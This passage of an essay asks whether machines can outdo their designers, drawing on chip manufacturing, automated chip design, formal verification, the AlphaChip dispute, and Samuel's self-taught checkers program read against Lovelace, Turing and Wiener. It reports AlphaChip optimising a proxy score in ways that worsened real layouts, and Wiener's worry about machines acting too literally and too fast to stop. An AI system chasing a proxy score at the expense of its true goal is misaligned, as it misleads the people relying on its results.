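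Intel's engineers therefore had a reason to copy similar to the bowyer's reason for keeping a traditional length. But they had designed most of what they copied, and they could run experiments. McDonald warned against using Copy Exactly to develop a new process, because someone has to make changes before there is anything worth copying.

A factory's behaviour can be hard to predict even when engineers understand its machines. Wafers return to the same kinds of equipment many times, so a delay in one place affects queues elsewhere. Courtland Hilton, who managed factory simulation at Intel, described a rule that wafers had to return to the very same machine for certain steps. Staff expected this to reduce output and had started buying expensive equipment to make up for it. A simulation of the whole factory showed that effects elsewhere would cancel out the expected loss, so Intel avoided spending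 many millions of dollars.

Hilton also reported a simplified simulation in which moving one batch of wafers in a queue increased average production time by up to 50%. He did not know how far this applied to real factories. The example about equipment is more convincing, because the simulation gave experienced people reason to abandon a specific prediction they had made.

### Moving skill between factories and firms

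A company can copy a factory's equipment without copying the skill of the people who run it. DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* discusses a 2023 article by the journalist John Naughton about the difficulties the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC had bringing production to the United States. Naughton attributed much of the trouble to people and what they knew, rather than to finance or technology.

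He compared it with Harry Collins's research on the TEA laser. Physicists had published thorough descriptions of the laser, but Collins found that nobody could make one work without first spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one.

The laser is better evidence for tacit knowledge than TSMC's factory, because a company building a factory in another country has many problems at once, and Naughton was commenting on the Financial Times's reporting, not on a study of his own. Collins's physicists had good instructions and still failed, as Thwaites did with his iron. The visitors' success also shows that the skill could be passed on.

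Intel had learned from Japanese manufacturers in this way. In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies were making chips so much more cheaply and reliably that some academics advised Intel to give up manufacturing. Barrett took planeloads of colleagues to see Japanese factories and visited about 20 times himself. After about two years, they concluded that the Japanese were applying good engineering and statistics with great discipline, and doing nothing secret or especially sophisticated. Intel then trained its whole staff in these methods. By 1990, Japanese executives were visiting Intel to see how it made chips.

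Copy Exactly also depended on visits. Engineers from the original factory and the new one inspected both production lines together and reported any differences. They passed on a written recipe, but they also had to see how other people used it.

No single company has all the skills needed to make an advanced chip. NVIDIA designed Blackwell but has no factory that could make it, so TSMC manufactures it. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. According to the University of Illinois page, five companies supply most of the silicon crystals, and four of the seven largest mask makers are in Japan.

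ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and it took more than 30 years to turn the idea into a machine that chipmakers could use commercially. The wavelength, the use of tin droplets and the formula for resolution are all public, but other companies lack ASML's suppliers and its experience of making the parts work together.

### What a crowd could do

The organised group can do every step with its factories and software, since it makes chips every day. A harder test is whether a large crowd could do every step with hand tools and paper, without those machines or any others that do the same job.

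| Step | What one person lacks | Whether a crowd could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Purifying silicon and growing the crystal | Body: nobody can remove impurities atom by atom | No |
| Cutting and polishing wafers | Body: hands can do this roughly, but not to the required flatness | No |
| Deposition and resist coating | Body: the films are too thin and must be too even | No |
| Computing the mask | Calculation: there are too many edges | In principle, but far too slowly |
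| Lithography | Body: the lines are too small and the movements too fast | No |
| Etching and doping | Body: hands can etch roughly, but cannot control the result finely enough | No |
| Wiring layers | Body: the wires are too small and numerous | No |
| Testing | Body and calculation: signals are too fast, and there are too many to check | Only the calculations |
| Packaging | Body: hands can assemble simple packages, but not the finest connections | Only for simple chips |
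| Running the whole process | Knowledge: no one has mastered every step | It could share the knowledge, but not do the work |

By this test, a lithography machine exceeds all its designers together at printing fine lines. Adding more designers would not help, whereas enough people could lift a winch's load by hand. A mask program's advantage is speed. A crowd that knew the method could do the same work, but it would take far too long.

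Even with all its equipment, the group cannot make every chip work or print lines narrower than the optics allow in a single exposure. Hilton thought that modern factories were too complicated for people to optimise without simulations. These problems limit how well the group can make chips, but they don't prevent it from carrying out any of the steps.

### Whether somebody specified every step

Someone who believes that machines only do what people put into them can reply that people still specified everything. Engineers chose the tin, the laser pulses and the temperature of each furnace, and programmers wrote the software that calculates the masks. The factory may work faster and more precisely than its designers, but on this view it only carries out their instructions.

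The reply is a good reason to credit people for a chip that they could not make by hand. But an engineer can specify that a machine should hit 50,000 droplets a second without being able to hit even one by hand.

People also didn't always know what they were specifying. Somebody chose the length of Intel's cooling hose, but probably not for its effect on chips. Somebody also typed the faulty recipe, and the factory ran it, though nobody had intended the result.

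Computed masks are the hardest case for the reply. Engineers specify the pattern they want, the physics of the printing and how much error they will accept. A program then computes the curves and extra marks on the mask, which the engineers do not specify. A defender can correctly say that these shapes followed from the instructions, but the engineers had to run the program to find out what the shapes were.

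## How computers came to design computer chips

A mask program starts from an intended pattern, and software also generates most of that pattern. In 1970, people drew and placed the few thousand transistors on a chip by hand, but nobody did this for the 336 billion transistors in NVIDIA's Rubin processor.

### Drawing the Intel 4004

The microprocessor that Hoff, Mazor and Faggin developed went on sale in 1971 as the Intel 4004. According to Intel, it had 2,300 transistors and circuit lines 10 micrometres wide. Someone drawing one transistor a second would draw them all in under 40 minutes. Nvidia's Rubin chip has about 146 million times as many transistors as the 4004.

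The work took much of 1970. Masatoshi Shima, an engineer from the Japanese calculator company that had ordered the chip, checked the logic while Faggin worked 70 to 80 hours a week, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame Intel 4004 Microprocessor*. Elektor's *The Birth of the Microprocessor* notes that Intel's staff were used to memory chips, whose features repeat much more than a processor's.

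Draftsmen drew the layout on paper, with separate drawings for five manufacturing steps. Technologizer's *4004!* (2011) describes how workers then traced enlarged versions onto Rubylith, a masking film, and painstakingly cut parts of it away. A camera shrank the result to make a mask. People also checked the layout by eye. In The Chip Letter's *Robert Noyce And The Road To El Dorado*, Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce comes into the layout room to help Shima look for mistakes. The first wafer of 4004s did not work at all, but that was because the factory had left out a step.

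This method could not have produced Rubin. If laying out the 4004 had taken only a month, Rubin would take 12 million years at the same pace. Enough people could share the drawing, but they would make mistakes. Suppose a careful draftsman gets one transistor in 10,000 wrong. The 4004 would then have about a one in five chance of containing an error, which Noyce and Shima might well find. Rubin would have more than 33 million errors.

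### Mead and Conway's rules

Before software could take over chip design, someone had to make it simple enough to describe to a computer. In the 1970s, designers had to know a great deal about the factory that would make their chip, such as how close together it could print two wires. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox reduced this knowledge to a short list of rules, which they published in their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980).

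Carver Mead and Lynn Conway wrote their rules for chip layout as multiples of a single length, λ (lambda). A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from its neighbour. In a factory with a λ of 2 micrometres, the wire had to be at least 6 micrometres wide. If a better process reduced λ to 1 micrometre, the same drawing worked at half the size.

The rules wasted some space, because λ had to be large enough for the least precise step. But students could learn them quickly, and a program could check designs against them by measuring rectangles. In 1979, people at a dozen American universities sent in designs over a computer network, and a factory made them side by side on shared wafers. Most of these designers never had to visit a chip factory. The work is still divided this way, with NVIDIA designing chips that TSMC makes. Each advanced factory now has thousands of its own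 rules instead of ones based on λ, and software checks designs against them.

Standard cells simplified the work further. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as one that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Specialists design each cell once and measure its speed and power use. Cells in the same library usually have the same height, so a program can line up millions of copies in rows without any information about the transistors inside.

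### What the engineer writes and what the software works out

An engineer who wants a circuit to add two 64-bit numbers can declare the inputs and output in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and then write one line:

`assign sum = a + b;`

The line specifies what the circuit must do but not how. A logic synthesis program turns it into a netlist, which lists the standard cells to use and the connections between them.

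When designing an adder, the program mainly has to choose how to handle carries. When people add 1 to 9,999 on paper, they can't fill in the leftmost column until a carry has passed through all the others. The simplest adder works the same way. If each column takes 10 picoseconds, 64 columns take 640, which is too long if the chip's clock allows only 500.

A faster circuit starts on all the columns at once. In binary, a column produces a carry by itself if both its digits are 1, and passes on a carry from the right if exactly one of them is. The circuit then combines neighbouring columns into pairs, pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on. A pair produces a carry if its left column does, or if its right column does and the left one passes it on. Six rounds are enough for 64 columns, because 2<sup>6</sup> is 64. At 20 picoseconds a round, the carries take 120 picoseconds.

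The fast adder needs more cells and wires, so it takes up more space and uses more power. Many other groupings lie between these two designs, and the best one depends on the deadline. The engineer sets the deadline, and the program looks for a small circuit that meets it.

The remaining steps turn the netlist into shapes for the mask. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe a typical sequence using commercial software:

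1. Placement gives every component a position. The program first places the macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, and then fits the standard cells around them.
2. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal, so that distant parts of the chip keep time together.
3. Routing draws the wires through several layers of metal.
4. The software then improves the routed design and measures its timing, power use and violations of the factory's rules.

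Timing analysis adds up the delays of the cells and wires along each path a signal can take. If a path is too slow, the software may move its cells closer together, swap in faster ones or rearrange the logic. Engineers often have to repeat earlier steps, because a change that speeds up one path can slow another.

The quality of a placement depends on wires that do not exist yet, so programs use an estimate. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, an article by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, explains the usual one. The program draws the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect, and adds its width to its height:

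length ≈ (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), the estimate is 3 + 5, or 8. This sum is easy, but choosing positions that keep the total low over millions of connections is very hard. One processor that Cheng and colleagues used as a test has 133 macros of equal size. With exactly 133 places to put them, there would be about 10<sup>226</sup> arrangements.

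### Why checking passed to machines

Once software produces the design, a person can't check it by looking, and testing every case would take too long. A 64-bit adder adds two 64-bit numbers, so it has 2<sup>128</sup> possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If Nvidia's Rubin GPU could test one pair with each operation at its peak rate, it would need more than 200 trillion years to test them all.

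Engineers long relied on testing a sample of cases, but in 1994 Intel's new Pentium processor turned out to have a serious flaw that testing had missed. The mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers when he noticed that the chip sometimes divided wrongly. In one well-known example, the Pentium gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, when the correct answer begins 1.33382. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 gives a number that is 256 too small.

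The Pentium calculated quotients one digit at a time, using a table to choose each digit. Five entries that a division could reach contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Intel estimated that the fault would affect one in nine billion random divisions. A billion random tests would therefore have had about a 90% chance of missing it. Intel offered to replace the chips, and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

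Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a circuit is right for every input. The simple adder shows how this is possible. In each column, let *a* and *b* be the two digits, *c* the carry coming in, *s* the digit of the sum and *c*′ the carry going out. The column is correct if:

*a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c*′

There are only eight combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, so a person can check them all in a minute. The next step is to multiply each column's equation by its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and add up all 64. Each carry between columns appears once on both sides and cancels. With no carry into the first column, the remaining equation shows that the two inputs add up to the sum, counting the last carry as a 65th digit. The eight checks are therefore enough to prove the result for all 2<sup>128</sup> cases.

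The proof relies on the problem's structure, as with Ashby's thousand components. The fast adder is harder to check than the simple one, but a program can prove that the two always give the same output. Soon after the Pentium error, J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a proof-checking program to show that the division routine in a rival processor, AMD's K5, was correct. Intel also adopted formal methods for its arithmetic circuits. Engineers still run enormous numbers of simulated tests, because proof programs can run out of time or memory on a whole processor.

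Software now checks layouts as well. In 2008, a programmer helping to build a giant replica of the 4004 for Intel's museum wrote a program that worked out the connections from the original masks and compared them with the circuit diagram. The program repeated some of the checking that Noyce and Shima had done by eye.

A proof only shows that a circuit matches its specification. If an engineer who wants an adder types a minus sign instead of a plus, the software will build a subtractor and prove that it matches the specification.

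### The dispute over learned layouts

Conventional placement programs follow methods that people worked out. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program could learn on its own how to place macros. They said it produced layouts as good as people's or better in less than six hours. Google later named the program AlphaChip.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to favour actions that lead to better scores. It places macros one at a time on a grid and gets its score after the last one. Routing the whole chip for each attempt would take too long, so the score is a substitute called the proxy cost, which Cheng and colleagues calculated as:

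cost = wirelength + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. A lower cost is better.

Google held AlphaChip to a demanding standard by comparing it with human designers who used software tools. According to *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early version of the research, a professional team had improved the manual layouts over several weeks, with feedback from commercial design software.

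Critics doubted that AlphaChip had won. Markov objected that the *Nature* paper gave results for only five blocks of Google's own chips, which outsiders could not obtain, and did not say how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. The six-hour figure also excluded the time spent training AlphaChip on 20 other blocks. His article relied on other people's experiments and on an unpublished Google study. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that he had co-written that study without saying so, and that he worked for a company selling rival software.

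In 2023, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that in their own tests Google's program, AlphaChip, did worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros. It keeps changes that help and, especially early on, some that do harm, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. Goldie and colleagues answered that the tests had skipped AlphaChip's pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience as Google had, stopped training too soon and used old chip technology.

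These were reasonable objections, and an expanded version of the San Diego study in 2025 dealt with most of them. Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google had released, trained it for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested, and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. On the only 7-nanometre design that Google had made public, their copy of AlphaChip scored better than Google's published run, which suggests that they were using it properly, but annealing scored better than both.

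The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in an academic model of 7-nanometre technology. Lateness is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Total lateness | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, after practice | 0.908 | 8.9 metres | 1,449 nanoseconds | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 metres | 425 nanoseconds | 10 hours |
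| Human experts | 1.186 | 6.5 metres | 357 nanoseconds | Under 12 hours |

On the BlackParrot processor, AlphaChip easily beat the human experts on the score it was trained to improve, but its finished layout needed 36% more wire than theirs and missed its timing targets by four times as much. The score was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. When Cheng and colleagues compared 30 layouts of another processor in pairs, the layout with the better score had less wire about 70% of the time, but the score predicted timing hardly better than chance. Goldie and colleagues reply that programs often learn well from imperfect scores. That is true in general, but AlphaChip's finished layout of BlackParrot was still worse than the experts'.

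AlphaChip had less lateness than annealing in six of nine tests, though annealing needed less wire in seven. Cheng and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since Kahng had helped develop one of the methods Google claimed to have beaten. But they published their test designs and scripts so that others could repeat the work.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind trial on 20 blocks of its own chips. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then two commercial programs. Google has also used AlphaChip's layouts in real products, including 25 in one generation of its AI chips. The engineers in the trial had good reason to care about quality, but the trial was internal and nobody outside Google can repeat it. *Communications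 of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results and received none. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results.

AlphaChip may well do better on Google's chips, which resemble the ones it practised on, than on public designs. The evidence does not support a general claim that it lays out chips better than people or older programs. Researchers have not settled the matter since, and one paper from 2026 has the title *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*

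The dispute is about whether reinforcement learning beats other software, which matters less to the question of whether software can beat people. In all nine of Cheng's tests, a commercial placement program that uses no reinforcement learning produced layouts that needed less wire than the human experts' layouts. Its BlackParrot layout needed 6.1 metres and took about 40 minutes. The experts' layouts had less lateness in seven of the nine tests. Even the "human" layouts depended heavily on software, because the experts placed only the macros and left hundreds of thousands of standard cells to a program.

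### AlphaEvolve's change to a Google circuit

AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, works on the written description instead of the layout. It uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to propose changes to computer code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people have to provide instructions, starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores each result. AlphaEvolve keeps the best correct versions and uses them to prompt further proposals.

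In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming AI chip. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but the new version removed some unnecessary bits. To illustrate, the product of two 4-bit numbers is at most 15 × 15, or 225, which fits in 8 bits, so a circuit that set aside 9 bits would waste wires and switches on a digit that was always 0.

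Google's own chip designers checked that the new circuit was correct, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Outsiders could not check it; the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that Google had not let anyone else use or study the system. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* quoted an outside researcher who found the accompanying paper "quite spectacular", but he was not testing the circuit.

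A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the silicon. The announcement does not give the circuit's size, speed or power use, or name anyone outside Google who checked it. Synthesis programs also remove logic that cannot affect the output, so tidying a circuit's description does not always improve the chip much.

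The best-measured example of a new circuit is an adder. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning at NVIDIA to choose how an adder groups its columns. The program had no human designs to copy. It proposed a grouping, and a synthesis program built and measured the circuit. For 64-bit adders, the resulting circuits occupied up to 30.2% less area than earlier designs at the same speed. Some were also smaller and faster than the adders in a commercial design tool. These are NVIDIA's own measurements, but an adder's area and delay are much easier to define than the quality of a whole layout.

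### What the designer still supplies

The human designer of an adder now contributes four main things. The goal is the line of Verilog that specifies a sum. The constraints are the deadline and the limits on space and power. The abstractions leave out details, as when a synthesis program treats a standard cell as a box with a known delay. The acceptance test determines whether the result is good enough, and for an adder it can be a proof.

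AlphaChip's designers chose a score that was too loosely connected to what they wanted, and on BlackParrot the program optimized the score in ways that made the chip worse. Human ideas can also help the search itself. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that the system found some of its faster methods of matrix multiplication only after researchers had added their own ideas to the starting program.

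People may come to share some of the four jobs with programs. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) covers language-model programs that write Verilog and others that write the statements a formal checker should prove. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists design and verification products that the design-software makers Cadence and Siemens announced in February 2026. If one program wrote both the circuit and its acceptance test, the same mistake could affect both, just as three copies of a chess program can choose the same bad move.

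The American engineer Robert Lucky thought that design tools contain what other engineers have learned. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, he described meeting a young engineer whose prototype chip had more than 2 billion transistors. Lucky asked how anyone could design something so complex. The engineer said that the tools were "pretty awesome" and that he had a large collection of ready-made cells.

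According to Lucky, the tools turn many engineers' years of experience into rules, including "intricacies none of them know except collectively". The software does mathematics that its user has forgotten or never learned. Each engineer works on one layer and trusts the people who designed the layers next to it. On this view, a chip designer with software resembles Hume's carpenter.

This is a good account of standard cells, factory rules and much of synthesis. When a program chooses the fast adder over the simple one, it uses a method that engineers invented and wrote down.

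NVIDIA's adders are harder to explain in this way. Engineers supplied the cells, the method of measurement and the rules for combining columns, but not the groupings that turned out best. If engineers had known these groupings, they would presumably have used them in the earlier designs. Ordinary placement is a smaller example of the same thing. People wrote the program that found a 6.1-metre layout for BlackParrot, but none of them had that layout in mind.

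Lucky is therefore right about where the methods come from, but the designs they produce can still be new to everyone. An engineer who followed either program by hand would be in the same position as the clerk with the chess program.

Engineers can use such designs safely because checking a design is often much easier than finding it. NVIDIA's engineers can prove that an unfamiliar adder adds correctly, measure its area and time its slowest path, even if they would never have thought of the design themselves. Chess players have no comparable test for most positions, so they may not accept that a machine's move was better until they have lost the game.

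## Lovelace's objection and programs that outplay their programmers

In the 1950s the American engineer Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. People unimpressed by such programs usually say that a computer does only what somebody told it to do. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known version of this objection in 1843, about a century before anyone built the kind of machine she was discussing.

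### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

The Analytical Engine was a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. It would have taken its instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom. Lovelace translated an article about the engine by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added long notes. In Note G, she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematics but could not anticipate any mathematical truth.

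Lovelace claimed that a computer cannot originate anything. People have also used this passage to support two claims she did not make: that a computer cannot surprise us and that it cannot outperform us.

Lovelace expected the engine to outperform people, and gave the example of astronomers who had calculated the moon's motion. They had published about 295 coefficients describing small disturbances in its path. They disagreed about whether 14 of these were positive or negative, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. She thought that calculation errors were the most common cause of such disagreements, and that the engine would eliminate these errors.

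Lovelace also accepted that the engine could produce mild surprises. People could make up formulas, run them on the engine and get numbers they would not otherwise have thought to calculate, though she considered this little more than an amusement. She thought that rewriting mathematics for the engine might also help mathematicians see their subject differently.

A person can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. Lovelace described eliminating nine unknown quantities from ten equations. This takes 330 repetitions of the same three operations (multiply, multiply, subtract), but three cards would be enough to order them all because the engine could reuse its cards. Someone who punched those cards would know the method but not the answers. Lovelace said explicitly that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had already worked out.

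This makes her claim about origination harder to assess. The answer follows completely from the cards and the starting numbers, so in one sense people put it into the machine, even though nobody had it in mind.

### Turing's replies

Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations hastily and got them wrong. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. Most people know the rules of long division without knowing what 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is.

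Turing's reply refutes the claim that computers cannot surprise us, but surprise is a low standard, since dice surprise people too. The reply does not show that a machine can outperform anyone, because a chess program can surprise its programmer by giving away its queen. It also leaves open whether machines can originate anything. Turing expected critics to credit the creative act to the person who is surprised, not to the machine. He answered that the same could be said when a person or a book surprises us. That is fair, but it shows only that surprise is poor evidence of originality in anyone.

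Turing's better reply to Lovelace was that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from something his teachers taught him, or from applying well-known principles. If originality means being free of such influences, people don't have it either. Any definition that people can meet must allow for them, so the programmers' influence on a machine does not rule out originality.

Turing's other reply was that machines might learn. He suggested writing a program comparable to a child's mind, which would be simpler than one with an adult's abilities, and teaching it through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

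Learning bears on all three claims. A teacher who cannot follow what happens inside a pupil will sometimes be surprised by what the pupil does. The pupil's abilities also come partly from experiences the teacher did not arrange. And pupils sometimes surpass their teachers. But in 1950 learning machines were still a proposal. Turing had taught a small machine a few things and did not consider the experiment a real success. That same year, according to Scientific American, Shannon called the inability to learn from mistakes the chief weakness of a chess-playing machine.

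### How Samuel's program chose a move

Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of play, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

He chose a game because games have definite rules and goals, and checkers because its rules are simpler than those of chess. No one then knew a method that guaranteed at least a draw. Exploring every path through the game would mean considering about 10<sup>40</sup> moves. At three moves every billionth of a second, this would take about 10<sup>21</sup> centuries.

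The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead. It usually examined every line of play for at least three moves, and went further if pieces were about to be captured, since a score taken halfway through an exchange would be misleading. It then gave each final position a score:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>16</sub>*t*<sub>16</sub>

Each *t* compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as how freely their pieces can move. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. Suppose freedom of movement has a weight of 4 and control of the centre a weight of 2. If the program's side is 3 points ahead in movement and 1 point behind in the centre, these features add 12 − 2, or 10, to its score. The program calculated the difference in pieces separately.

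The program's opponent would choose the replies that were worst for the program, so it could not just head for the position with the highest score. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +8 and −3, while another allows replies that lead to +2 and +4. A sensible opponent would answer the first move with the reply worth −3, so the program should play the second, which guarantees at least +2. The program applied this reasoning backwards from the final positions to the current one.

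### How it learned

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them. If a three-move search ended in a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game significantly would take at least 20 times as many positions. He rated this version somewhat better than an average novice.

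The other kind of learning changed the scoring formula. Samuel set up two players, Alpha and Beta, in the program. Alpha adjusted its formula about 20 times in an average game, while Beta kept the same formula throughout.

Suppose Alpha gives the current position a score of +2. After each side has moved, it looks ahead from the new position and gets +6. The later score takes more of the game into account, so the earlier one was probably too low. Features that had raised the earlier score should therefore count for more, and those that had lowered it should count for less. The program kept a running record of how reliably each feature pointed in the right direction and set the weights from this record. If one feature's record was three times as strong as another's, it got 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, times the weight. If a feature consistently pointed the wrong way, the program reversed its sign,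 so that what had counted as an advantage now counted as a disadvantage.

The formula used 16 features at a time, with 22 more in reserve. After each move, the program gave a mark to the weakest feature in use. Once a feature had about eight marks, the program moved it to the back of the reserve queue and replaced it with the feature at the front.

If Alpha won a game, Beta took over its formula. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This large change was meant to move Alpha off a formula that no small adjustment could improve.

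Using a formula to correct itself is somewhat circular. Samuel noticed that if the formula merely counted the squares on the board, every prediction would come true and the program would learn nothing. To avoid this, he had to supply the program's goal himself, by including a fixed feature that treated having more pieces than the opponent as good. The program could then discover how to pursue that goal. If he had given the feature the opposite sign, the program would have become better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

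### How well it played

In a first series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The play was extremely poor in the first seven games. During games 15 to 21, fairly good amateurs who tried the program called it "tricky but beatable". By the end, it was close to the level of a better-than-average player, but its learning was erratic. At least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some time, and two of them later regained it with their signs reversed.

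Samuel found several causes. Bad moves by an opponent could mislead the program, new features became dominant on too little evidence, and spectacular moves got credit that belonged to the quieter moves that set them up. After he made corrections, Alpha played a second series of 28 games, winning 18, losing 4 and drawing 6. He warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula in some of the games.

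These results only compare the program with other versions of itself. The claim about Samuel is more impressive but still shows only modest skill at checkers, since a machine can exceed its designer without coming close to the best human players. Games averaged 68 moves, and the program usually took up to about 30 seconds per move. At that speed, it could play about 14 to 18 games in 8 or 10 hours, and after that many games amateurs in the first series still found it beatable. Years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that a greatly improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

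Some of the program's advantage over Samuel was brute analysis, in Ashby's sense. It took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position, so it could score up to 4,000 in 30 seconds, which no person can do. But Samuel also did not know the right weights, or even whether some of the features were good or bad. The program found weights that worked, so it seems to have improved on his judgement as well.

Samuel still supplied the rules, the goal and the list of 38 features. Many of the features were loosely related to ideas that experts used, though he could not define some of those ideas well enough to program them. He had found others more or less by accident, including a measure of how far the pieces were spread out on either side of a diagonal. He wanted the program to generate its own features but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. But he deliberately did not teach it standard openings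 or other expert techniques.

### Wiener against Samuel

In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was checkers programs that could beat their own programmers. People who had played these programs said they showed originality, both in unexpected tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. Wiener concluded that such machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

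Samuel replied in the same journal that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

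Samuel took this side even though his own program had outplayed him. He and Wiener agreed about how well the program played, since Wiener's best example was that result, and Samuel had no reason to deny that the program could surprise him. They disagreed about whether it had originated anything, and much of that disagreement depends on what "put in" means.

Samuel was right if people put into a program everything that follows from their instructions and data, because his program's final weights followed from its fixed rules and the games it had played. But the same is true of any program that works as written, however well it plays, so this places no limit on what programs can do. Wiener was right if people put in only what they know or have in mind, because Samuel did not know those weights.

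The second meaning is more useful for deciding whether a designer supplied a machine's ability. The knowledge that certain weights win games came partly from the games. Samuel designed the procedure that collected this knowledge, but designing the procedure is different from having the knowledge. This also answers his remark about magic, since a process can follow its rules exactly and still produce something its designer did not know.

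Samuel was more convincing about the will. A weight on freedom of movement was at most a subsidiary aim, useful because it helped the program win pieces. Nothing in the program could have made it prefer a different game. But Wiener's warning applies even to machines without wills, because he was worried about machines that carry out their instructions too literally and too quickly for anyone to stop them. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production bankrupts its owner by filling his warehouse with bottles he cannot sell. Samuel's point about give-away checkers illustrates the same danger, since one wrong sign would have made the program learn to lose.

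Journalists kept repeating Lovelace's objection. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its program and data, and that people must tell it in minute detail what to do and how to do it. The first claim is true of Samuel's program. The second is only partly true, because Samuel had specified in detail how the program should learn, but not how it should weigh one feature against another. He had taken up machine learning because he hoped it would eventually spare programmers much of that detailed work.

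Two decades later, in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still thought that Wiener's followers did harm by blaming computers for human failings, but he now expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had considered beyond them. He agreed with Wiener's earlier statement that the dangers of machines came from our own stupidity and not from any independent will. He could therefore expect machines to outperform people at more and more tasks and still deny that they had purposes of their own.

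### Chess and Go after Samuel

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played more like Samuel's program than like a person. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had adjusted with help from a grandmaster. None of those engineers could have beaten Kasparov. But people had supplied so much of the formula that a defender of Lovelace could reasonably attribute the machine's advantage mostly to speed.

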